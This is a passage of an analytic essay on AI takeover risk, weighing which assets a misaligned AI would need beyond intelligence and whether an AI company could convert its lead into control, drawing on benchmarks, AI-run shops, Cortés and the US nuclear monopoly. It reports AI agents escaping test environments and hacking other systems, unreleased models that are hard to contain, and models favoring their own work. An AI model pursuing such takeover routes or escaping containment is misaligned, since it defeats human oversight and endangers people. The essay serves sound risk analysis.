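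In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models performed at a contractor's level when analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a firm where AIs review one another.

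With a score of 82%, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. But the shift to automation can be sudden once a model is good enough. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

Other tests of realistic work show a similar gap. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later managed 15.8%. The two results came eight months apart, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Some of the gain came from better tools and from a second agent that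 criticized the first one's work as a demanding client would, rather than from the model itself.

A test called AA-Briefcase comes closer to Hayek's problem. The agents get projects that would take weeks, and have to piece together what they need from thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best, but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. All the knowledge in these projects was written down and available to the agents, so codifying knowledge isn't enough for a central AI to use it well.

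### How much of its own research Anthropic has automated

According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast. The two figures cover different periods, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, but 45 times the code has clearly not produced 45 times the pace of improvement. One possible reason is that coding was only part of the work. If it was half, and became 45 times faster while everything else stayed the same, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 45) ≈ 1.96). The other half might include waiting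 for experiments to run and deciding which ones to try.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which calls for caution because Hong found that models favor their own output. Even half that share would be a big change in six months.

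*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a controlled trial that gives a cleaner measurement of a narrower task. People had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

### The search with 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October nobody knew what the new system does.

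A single agent would have needed more than two years to work the same number of hours. From Kim and colleagues' results, we would expect large teams to do this kind of work well. The agents can search different parts of a database with little communication, and the firm doesn't need all of them to succeed.

The dispute over credit is about who knew where to search. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic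 said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

If Mestre is right about the guidance, the case shows that AI can multiply the labor behind a good idea, but it is weaker evidence that AI can choose the idea. Needing people to choose would matter little to Anthropic, which employs biologists, but an AI secretly pursuing its own goals could not ask them where to look.

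### Choosing what is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of choice directly by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

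With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the best model may barely have beaten guessing, and the newer models may not be worse. The gap between models and people is less likely to be due to luck. But the test counts agreement with experts as correct, and experts can be wrong about which research will succeed, as leading radiologists were about the CT scanner. The result would be more worrying for Patel's firm if someone had tracked the proposals and found that the ones experts chose led to better research.

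### Shops run by AI

Running a small business is a modest test of whether an AI can turn ability into profit. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the San Francisco company Andon Labs put an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office and had AI-run stores and cafés within about a year.

At first a single agent called Claudius ran the whole business and failed to make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe some of its choices as "comically bad". Anthropic responded by adding ordinary corporate hierarchy. It gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week and required regular reports.

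Late in 2025 Claudius also ran a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), it was soon manipulated. Journalists enjoy manipulating an AI more than most customers do, but anyone who bargains with one has a reason to try.

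Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that opened in April 2026, was more ambitious. An agent named Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants with its camera off and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). Luna also ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

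*When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* reported that the shop had so far taken in only $2,000. Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that Luna could do each task individually but that "a strategic element" might be missing. New shops often lose money under human owners too, and without a comparable shop run by people we can't tell how much of the poor result was Luna's fault. The hiring is more informative. Luna had no trouble getting people to work for it, though it had a company to sign the contracts and pay the wages.

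### What improves with better models

The difficulty of finishing well-defined work is the friction shrinking fastest. The share of freelance projects that AI can complete has risen sixfold, Epoch has begun to automate its charts, and better models need fewer teammates for a given task. Anyone relying on these frictions to keep AI weak should expect them to shrink every few months.

Some other frictions have not clearly shrunk, but the evidence that they persist is thin:

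| Friction | Evidence that newer models have not solved it | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which research is worth doing | Newer models scored at or below chance on TASTE | Only 92 pairs, with tests three months apart |
| Behaving consistently | Some kinds of reliability do not improve in more advanced models | It comes from one study |
| Sharing the same blind spots | More accurate models make more similar mistakes | It comes from tests of models working separately |

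Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, which summarizes the study of consistency by Rabanser and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 committed medium or severe safety violations, such as taking unauthorized actions, on 6% and 12% of tasks, respectively. If a 6% risk applied independently to every task, an agent would get through 20 tasks without a violation only 29% of the time. An ordinary business can correct many of these violations, but an AI trying to stay hidden might have to avoid nearly all of them.

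Other frictions depend on the work rather than the model. If each step needs the result of the last, a faster agent can speed up the work, but adding more agents doesn't help. Nor does adding agents shorten experiments that take weeks or remove the need for a person's approval where the law requires it. These limits should persist through new generations of models, although a clever enough AI might find a way to do the work in fewer steps.

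The experiments also do not test the most radical version of Patel's proposal. Their agents mostly communicated in text, so they lost information much as people do. Kim and colleagues note that models might one day share their internal activity directly, which could make communication much more efficient and change how large a team can usefully grow. If copies could merge what they had learned in that way, results from today's teams would be a poor guide to how well those copies would work together.

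## What a misaligned AI would need beyond intelligence

An AI's copies would own nothing, no matter how well they pooled what they learned. EMI understood CT scanners better than anyone but lost the business partly because it lacked complementary assets such as factories and repair technicians. A misaligned AI trying to take control would start with fewer assets than EMI had and would need far more than EMI did.

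In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, says his team identified four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. It would have to have that aim, control the physical systems that could do the damage, get people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without people to support it. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

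Takeover is a different goal from extinction. An AI that ruled people could leave them running the power stations, so it might never have to survive without them, but it would have to govern them. It would need at least five kinds of asset besides intelligence:

| Asset | How an AI might get it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Earn it, or spend money that people entrust to it | Its owner collects what it earns, and governments can freeze accounts |
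| Computing power | Use its owner's computers, rent others or break into them | Chips are scarce, and owners can switch machines off |
| Human cooperation | Hire people, or ally with people who have aims of their own | People can refuse, cheat or report it |
| Physical production | Buy from existing factories, seize them or build new ones | Construction and testing take time |
| Ability to govern | Work through existing institutions or create new ones | Defeating opponents does not make them obey |

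Money and computing power are the closest to what Teece calls generic assets, because many suppliers offer much the same thing. Anyone with money can rent computers by the hour. An AI can also hire people, as Andon Labs' AI shopkeeper did, if a company signs the contracts. An AI might also take some assets. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But breaking into a computer is easier than keeping control of it, since the owner can still unplug it.

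### Building things takes time

Sceptics of takeover scenarios argue that a new weapon needs precise machinery, particular materials, practical know-how and repeated tests as well as a good design. They cite projects like the F-35 fighter, which took about fifteen years to get from its first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, which took about ten years to build and fit out. Drug developers run trials for years because nobody can calculate exactly what a new compound will do in the body, and an AI designing something equally unfamiliar would often have to experiment too.

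These examples show that such projects are slow, but not how much of the delay is unavoidable. Some of those fifteen years went to contracts, budgets and changes of plan. The Manhattan Project produced working bombs in about three years because a government at war gave it almost anything its leaders requested. A misaligned AI would need approval from fewer committees, but it would also have no government supporting it.

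Factories also depend on other factories. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) replies to the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of robot factories building more robot factories until they covered the Nevada desert. A manufacturer can't make far more of one advanced product unless its suppliers make more of every component, and somebody has to mine and transport the raw materials. According to the article, the robot revolution would take decades at best. Hanson made much the same point about self-sufficient colonies.

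Robots would also have to be very reliable to run a factory by themselves. Suppose a robot gets each step of a job right 96% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would finish a 20-step job without an error only 44% of the time. Unless an AI's robots did much better than that, the AI would need people to notice and correct the mistakes.

An AI would need more than capable robot hands to replace the people it depends on. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) points out that data centers depend on the people who maintain power grids and make chips, and that other organizations have found their expertise hard to copy. An AI that got rid of these people would have to survive on skills it had never tested. That is a good reason for an AI not to kill everyone early on, but a much weaker reason not to take control, because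 an AI in charge could keep these people working.

### Persuasion and long-range plans

Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler needed other people to carry out their plans. They won followers through their presence, speeches and record of success, and sceptics doubt that an AI communicating by text or video could inspire the same loyalty. An AI could employ a human figurehead, but it would then depend on that person. It could also pay or threaten people, but successful leaders have seldom relied on money and threats alone.

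The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, are also sceptical about manipulation. They compare it to getting a dog to give up a bone, where being much cleverer than the dog helps only to a limited extent. They accept that AI will surpass people at programming, hacking and much of science, but their main argument is that it is unlikely to gain a similar advantage at planning strategy over several years.

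Predictions become less accurate further into the future. A powerful weather model easily beats a rule of thumb for the next few days. Further ahead, small uncertainties grow until the model does no better than the seasonal average, and a better model hardly helps. Barak and Edelman think politics and business behave similarly, because they involve many unpredictable people reacting to one another. A plan to take over the world would have to work over years and across many countries, so extra intelligence would bring diminishing returns.

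Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2, yet the chief executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers.

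The figures suggest that leadership depends heavily on something other than intelligence. But they compare people within the ordinary human range, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it. Medical schools also select students by their exam results, which would raise doctors' scores regardless of how much intelligence medicine requires.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that developers can easily train an AI to make long plans. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from a reward, which may come only at the end. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, the system reaches the reward in 36% of attempts at a 20-step task, but in only about one in 28,000 attempts at a 200-step task. On the longer task, it has almost nothing to learn from. This obstacle has turned out to be less severe than it looked, since the length of tasks that models can complete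 has kept doubling every few months. Still, most of those tasks take hours or days and developers can repeat them thousands of times, whereas nobody can practice taking over the world that way.

Barak and Edelman also argue that people facing a scheming AI would have AI systems of their own, doing short tasks whose results people can check, such as writing a program or finding its flaws. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI, and they expect the AI-run company to have little advantage, if any. If they are right, a misaligned AI would have to outdo people equipped with AI tools, which is much harder than outdoing people alone. But this holds only if the tools serve the people using them, since misaligned AI engineers might side with the AI-run company.

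### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an AI wouldn't have to be a brilliant strategist. He assumes it can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they would succeed.

Developing such an AI would take far more computing than running it. Once training ended, its developer could use the same computers to run copies:

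number of copies = computing used for training ÷ computing needed to run one copy for a year

For example, suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. With as much computation as training took, the developer could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky gets a similar result, "several hundred million", from estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could also research how to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky compares them to a vast, skilled and hostile population on another planet that could reach us only through the internet, and thinks anyone would find such a population alarming.

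The comparison leaves out who owns the computers. In Karnofsky's example, a company would own them and choose what work the copies did, at least at first. Having many copies also helps less than it seems to if they all make the same mistakes, as the forecasters tested by Begin and colleagues often did. It helps most with work the copies can divide up and check, such as searching software for flaws.

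Karnofsky expects people to supply many of the missing assets. Because AI is profitable, companies would run enormous numbers of copies and might put them in charge of robots, vehicles and weapons. He does not think it would help much for many companies and governments to have their own AIs, because a balance of power among the owners would not protect people if the AIs cooperated with one another. The outcome would then depend on the total resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This argument depends heavily on his assumption that the AIs would coordinate. If each served its own user, or if they had incompatible goals, it would not make sense to count them as a single force.

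### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Christiano and Grace have both argued that a group would need enormous resources to defeat the rest of the world. Kokotajlo thinks history contains counterexamples, and describes three from the early sixteenth century:

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec Empire | Inca Empire | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |
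| Start | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local conditions | Many cities resented Aztec rule, and smallpox arrived during the war | Civil war and an epidemic | Local conflicts, but no epidemic |
| Outcome | The Aztec capital fell in 1521 | Spain completed its control by 1572 | Portugal held the ports by 1513 |

Cortés arrived knowing little about Mexico and without permission to conquer it. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The people of the capital then rose against the Spaniards and drove them out, inflicting heavy losses. The Spaniards took refuge in Tlaxcala, where people were already considering rebellion, and returned the next year with a much larger army.

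Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains all this. Steel armor, horses and guns gave the Spaniards an advantage in battle, but he doesn't think 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. Some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. Pizarro's plan resembled Cortés's, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for over a century. An AI might therefore need only to be somewhat better than its opponents in technology and cunning. Cortés improvised for two years, so the AI's plan wouldn't have to be very elaborate either, which partly answers Barak and Edelman.

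One objection is that the Spaniards did not win with a few hundred men. At the final assault on the capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Much of the conquest was an uprising by people who hated Aztec rule, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. Kokotajlo accepts the objection and concludes that an AI might likewise take sides in a human conflict and end up in charge. But Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies joined him because they already had a grievance, so a newcomer's chances depend partly on how divided its opponents are.

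The other objection is that Old World diseases, especially smallpox, played a leading part in the conquest of the Americas, as Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and other histories argue. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. He still held this view after reading several histories of the conquests.

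The reply is reasonable about the first stages in Mexico, but less convincing about the cases as a whole. The Inca Empire was suffering from plague and civil war when Pizarro arrived. Afonso's is the only case without an epidemic, but he took ports rather than an empire, and he had excellent ships and more support from home than the others. Kokotajlo suggests that disease may have helped the Spanish betray their allies and dominate Mexico after the capital fell. Smallpox may therefore have mattered more for governing Mexico than for winning the war.

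The conquerors also had assets that a misaligned AI would lack. They could fight in person, and they claimed to speak for a king, which may have helped Cortés and Pizarro get close to the emperors they captured. They also benefited from surprise. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, while the Inca emperor completely misjudged Pizarro and agreed to meet him. Once the Incas had more experience, they wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though they failed to retake their capital. People today would be harder to surprise, because they have read about Cortés and many have read about AI takeover.

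### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from its first test on July 16, 1945, until the Soviet Union's first test on August 29, 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* gives these dates and notes that the Soviet test surprised even those who had predicted its timing roughly correctly. In weaponry, the American lead was far greater than that of Cortés. Yet the United States did not gain control of the Soviet Union, and in June 1948 the Soviets felt able to cut off West Berlin by land.

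Part of the reason is that the United States had very few bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the Berlin crisis, gives the numbers:

| Year | American nuclear warheads |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

From 1946 to mid-1948, only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry atomic bombs, and they had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. Late that year General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command and ordered a simulated attack, in which not one crew hit its target.

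Secrecy made the problem harder to see. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, an early war plan called for dropping 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities when the stockpile held nine, because the planners had no reliable information about its size. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. When President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile, someone in the room thought he "looked grim and gray".

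Even a successful attack might not have been enough. The *Harmon Report* (1949), a secret American military study, considered a nuclear offensive against 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the bombs could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could muster about ten in Europe. American intelligence thought the Soviets could overrun the continent in about six months. To win, the United States would have had to raise a huge army and fight its way back into Europe.

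The United States had invented the atomic bomb but lacked enough of the complementary assets, though it could have acquired more. Its nuclear stockpile more than tripled in 1949, and a government set on conquest would presumably have started building sooner. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says that people at the time seriously discussed enlarging the arsenal and then threatening the Soviet Union with it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* attributes the decision not to do so to the moral, economic, political and human damage a nuclear war of conquest would have done. A discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* similarly suggests that Americans would not have accepted killing millions of people when nobody could call it self-defense.

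The monopoly may still have given the United States some influence. Stalin gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, and he let the Berlin blockade fail rather than risk a war. The study of the Berlin crisis credits American bombs with part of this caution, though it found little direct evidence of Soviet leaders' thinking when they decided on the blockade. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes that nuclear superiority won concessions in later crises, including the one over Cuba. Even if the monopoly did influence Soviet decisions, that influence fell far short of control.

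It is reassuring that a misaligned AI would also need something like the bombers and the army. But it might not care about killing millions of people, so it might go ahead where Truman's government held back. As noted in the discussion of nuclear weapons, a given lead is more dangerous when whoever has it is willing to use it. That also applies to people who might use an AI to seize power, since some have fewer scruples than others.

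### The inventor and the invention

When competitors adopt an invention, the inventor loses its lead but the invention spreads further. EMI lost the CT scanner business, but CT scanners did very well. General Electric's sales force, which helped ruin EMI, sold scanners to hospitals that EMI could never have served.

Nearly all the business evidence is about inventors. It bears directly on an AI company, whose rivals may copy its methods. A misaligned AI is in the scanner's position, because it is the invention. Events that hurt the company may leave the AI better off:

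| Event | Effect on the company | Effect on a misaligned AI it built |
|---|---|---|
| Many customers use the AI | More income, but rivals can train on its answers | More copies at work in more organizations |
| A thief copies the AI's files | A smaller lead | More copies, under another owner |
| Rivals build similar AIs | A smaller lead | New competitors, or possible partners |

Scanners had no goals, so they could not take advantage of their success. Nuclear weapons had no goals either, which is one of the main objections that Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises to comparing them with superintelligence. Governments kept nuclear weapons secure by controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command. With advanced AI, they would also have to control the system itself.

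Diffusion might therefore keep one company from dominating the others and still fail to prevent an AI takeover. Hanson could be right that leaks keep competitors level, but if those competitors were all AIs, they might still reach a compromise among themselves that left people out, as Yudkowsky warned in 2008.

Copies of one AI in many companies may share the same goals, but a rival company's AI may have very different ones. It might gain more by exposing a plot than by joining it, especially if it expected the winners to give it little. To work together, misaligned AIs would also have to agree on how to divide what they gained and trust one another to keep the agreement. We have little evidence about whether they could. If they couldn't, having many different AIs would offer people some protection.

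Copies of an AI don't control an organization just because they work there. Their power depends on what their users let them do. If a thousand companies each let an AI make payments, manage software and run machinery, its copies will have access to many of the assets on the list without having built or bought any of them. Slow adoption was bad for EMI, which needed sales, but it gives people some protection against a misaligned AI, as do the limits on AI's permissions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

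### Frictions slow defenders too

The people who would have to stop a takeover also work in organizations that take time to notice problems, agree on a response and carry it out. Even noticing a problem may be hard. American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb on paper filters, yet some senior American officials would not believe that the US nuclear monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. Modern War Institute doubts that anyone will have a comparable way to detect superintelligence. Governments may not know when a rival has built it, and may need time to recognize it in their own country.

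Computer security has a similar problem. Finding a flaw in software is mostly cognitive work, which AI can speed up. Fixing it requires a maintainer, sometimes a volunteer, to confirm the problem and write a patch that breaks nothing else. Every user then has to install the new version.

Defenders don't have to fix every flaw at once, because attackers exploit only a small share of them. Large companies can also act fast in an emergency. In July 2021, Microsoft released a patch for PrintNightmare, a serious flaw in Windows' printing software, about a week after instructions for exploiting it became public. Customers then had to install it.

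## Could an AI company turn its lead into control?

An AI company already has much of what a misaligned AI would have to earn or steal, including money, lawyers, thousands of employees and the legal right to run large data centers. But wealth wasn't enough for Xerox to capitalize fully on its research, or for Google, which was far richer, to capitalize fully on the transformer.

### Google and the transformer

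In June 2017, eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design that most leading language models still use. Earlier language systems mostly processed text one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage at once, so developers can split the work across many chips and train much bigger models. Google soon used transformers in translation and search. It also patented the design, but other companies built on it anyway, and within a year OpenAI released its first transformer-based language model.

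By early 2020 Google had a capable chatbot called Meena, and in 2021 it announced a stronger one, LaMDA. Google kept both from the general public because its managers worried about a chatbot saying false or offensive things under the company's name. Two of the project's engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release the chatbot, and they left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company, Character.AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and about two months later it had an estimated 100 million users.

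Google responded in February 2023 with a chatbot called Bard. After an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. So Google's managers had reason to worry about its reputation, even if waiting turned out to be expensive.

Wrong incentives fit this case best of the four causes of failure. Google earned about $162 billion from search advertising in 2022, more than half of Alphabet's revenue, and a person who gets a full answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an advertisement. OpenAI had no such business to protect. Weak protection from copying also fits, though Google partly chose it by publishing the paper. All eight authors eventually left Google, and seven of them founded companies, much as PARC's researchers had.

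Google had more data, users and chips than OpenAI, so missing assets don't explain its failure to capitalize on its research. It had also absorbed the knowledge needed to make a chatbot, since it had built one almost three years before ChatGPT. Google may have misjudged how much people would want a chatbot, but ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI's own staff too.

### The forecast that Google would be the next Xerox

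The online post *What is happening to Google now is pretty much textbook* compared Google with Xerox PARC. It argued that Google had invented many of the foundations of AI and everyone else was commercializing them. It considered Google's position worse than Xerox's because the new competitors also threatened search, Google's biggest source of money.

Ars Technica had already applied the comparison to Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, in a February 2019 article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Waymo Risks Repeating Silicon Valley's Most Famous Blunder* (2019). In 2015 Google was confident enough in its cars to send a blind man on a ride alone in Austin. Yet the commercial service Waymo launched in December 2018 had a safety driver in every car and only a few hundred customers. Several readers objected that a slow launch was sensible because a self-driving car can kill people when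 it fails. One asked whether anybody was overtaking Google, and another was sure that driverless cars would never share the road with ordinary ones.

Neither forecast has held up well. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and in February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By then two rivals had given up. Uber had sold its self-driving unit, and General Motors had stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise. Waymo had used its lead to take the market but not to make a profit, and it still needed large sums from investors. In late 2026 Google's Gemini models are among the strongest publicly available, alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google also rehired Shazeer in 2024, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

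The comparison was right that Google's delay helped others become serious rivals. In September, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race. But Google recovered, as Seagate did after cancelling its small disk drive, because its other assets gave it time. Xerox's sales force and repair technicians suited copiers much better than personal computers, whereas Google's chips, data centers and advertising income suited AI very well. Two cases can't show how often companies recover this way, but they are a useful correction because commentators had picked both companies as likely failures.

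The transformer spread to competitors within a year, so discovering it gave Google nothing like a monopoly. But a rich company can miss its first chance and later regain the lead, so an early commercial failure is a poor reason to stop worrying about what it might do later.

### Models the companies keep to themselves

By November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their best systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described internal models far more powerful than the public ones. Outsiders can see some evidence of this in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs.

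The sources also said the companies had found these models difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed anyone could release the models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He wanted the time to improve alignment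 and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

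Outsiders can't easily tell how large a sacrifice this is. One skeptical commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. By Amodei's account the sacrifice is large, since six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), called his essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement.

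LaMDA did little for Google while it stayed in the laboratory. Anthropic's unreleased models are different, because a model that can do AI research helps its owner even if nobody can buy it. A company could therefore stop selling its best model and keep getting further ahead. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Amodei proposes a waiting period to deal with this. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep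 using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier written about the benefits of gaining an extra year or two.

A company that waited even 37 days while its rivals didn't would use up about 40% of a three-month lead, so each company has a reason to want the same rule for everybody.

### What a company gives up by selling

A company that sells its best model makes money but also helps its rivals catch up, so whether selling is worthwhile depends partly on how long the race will last.

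Suppose that selling a model lets rivals close one month of the company's lead, but the income buys enough extra computing to speed up the company's research by 10%. Over a year the company gains an extra 1.2 months of progress, so it ends up slightly further ahead than if it had kept the model private. Over six months it gains only 0.6 months, which is less than it gave away. If its managers expected the race to be over in two months, selling would have to speed up research by 50% to make up for the lost month. So a company that cares mainly about its lead should become less willing to sell as it comes to believe that the decisive period is near. Delays in getting chips would make selling even less attractive.

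A company can run on investors' money instead of customers' for a while. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record before its stock market debut on November 19, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Nolan notes that its shares then rose about 7% after it announced the training delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence of whether shareholders would accept years without new products. But while Seagate's managers cancelled a drive that their customers didn't want, Anthropic's investors haven't pushed it to sell everything it can build, at least so far.

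Some people at the companies want a middle course, according to Mills, in which the most advanced models stay inside and outsiders use them only through products for business, science or mathematics. This is fairly close to the business plan of UberTool, the imaginary company that Hanson thought investors should doubt. The $81 billion suggests that such a plan might not fail for lack of money, but it doesn't show that the plan would work, since Anthropic's investors were buying shares in a company with many paying customers.

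### Seizing power with fewer helpers

UberTool planned to dominate most industries, but a company can do that without controlling a government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could make it easier to seize control of a government by removing the need for human cooperation. People who seize power need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the country and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse.

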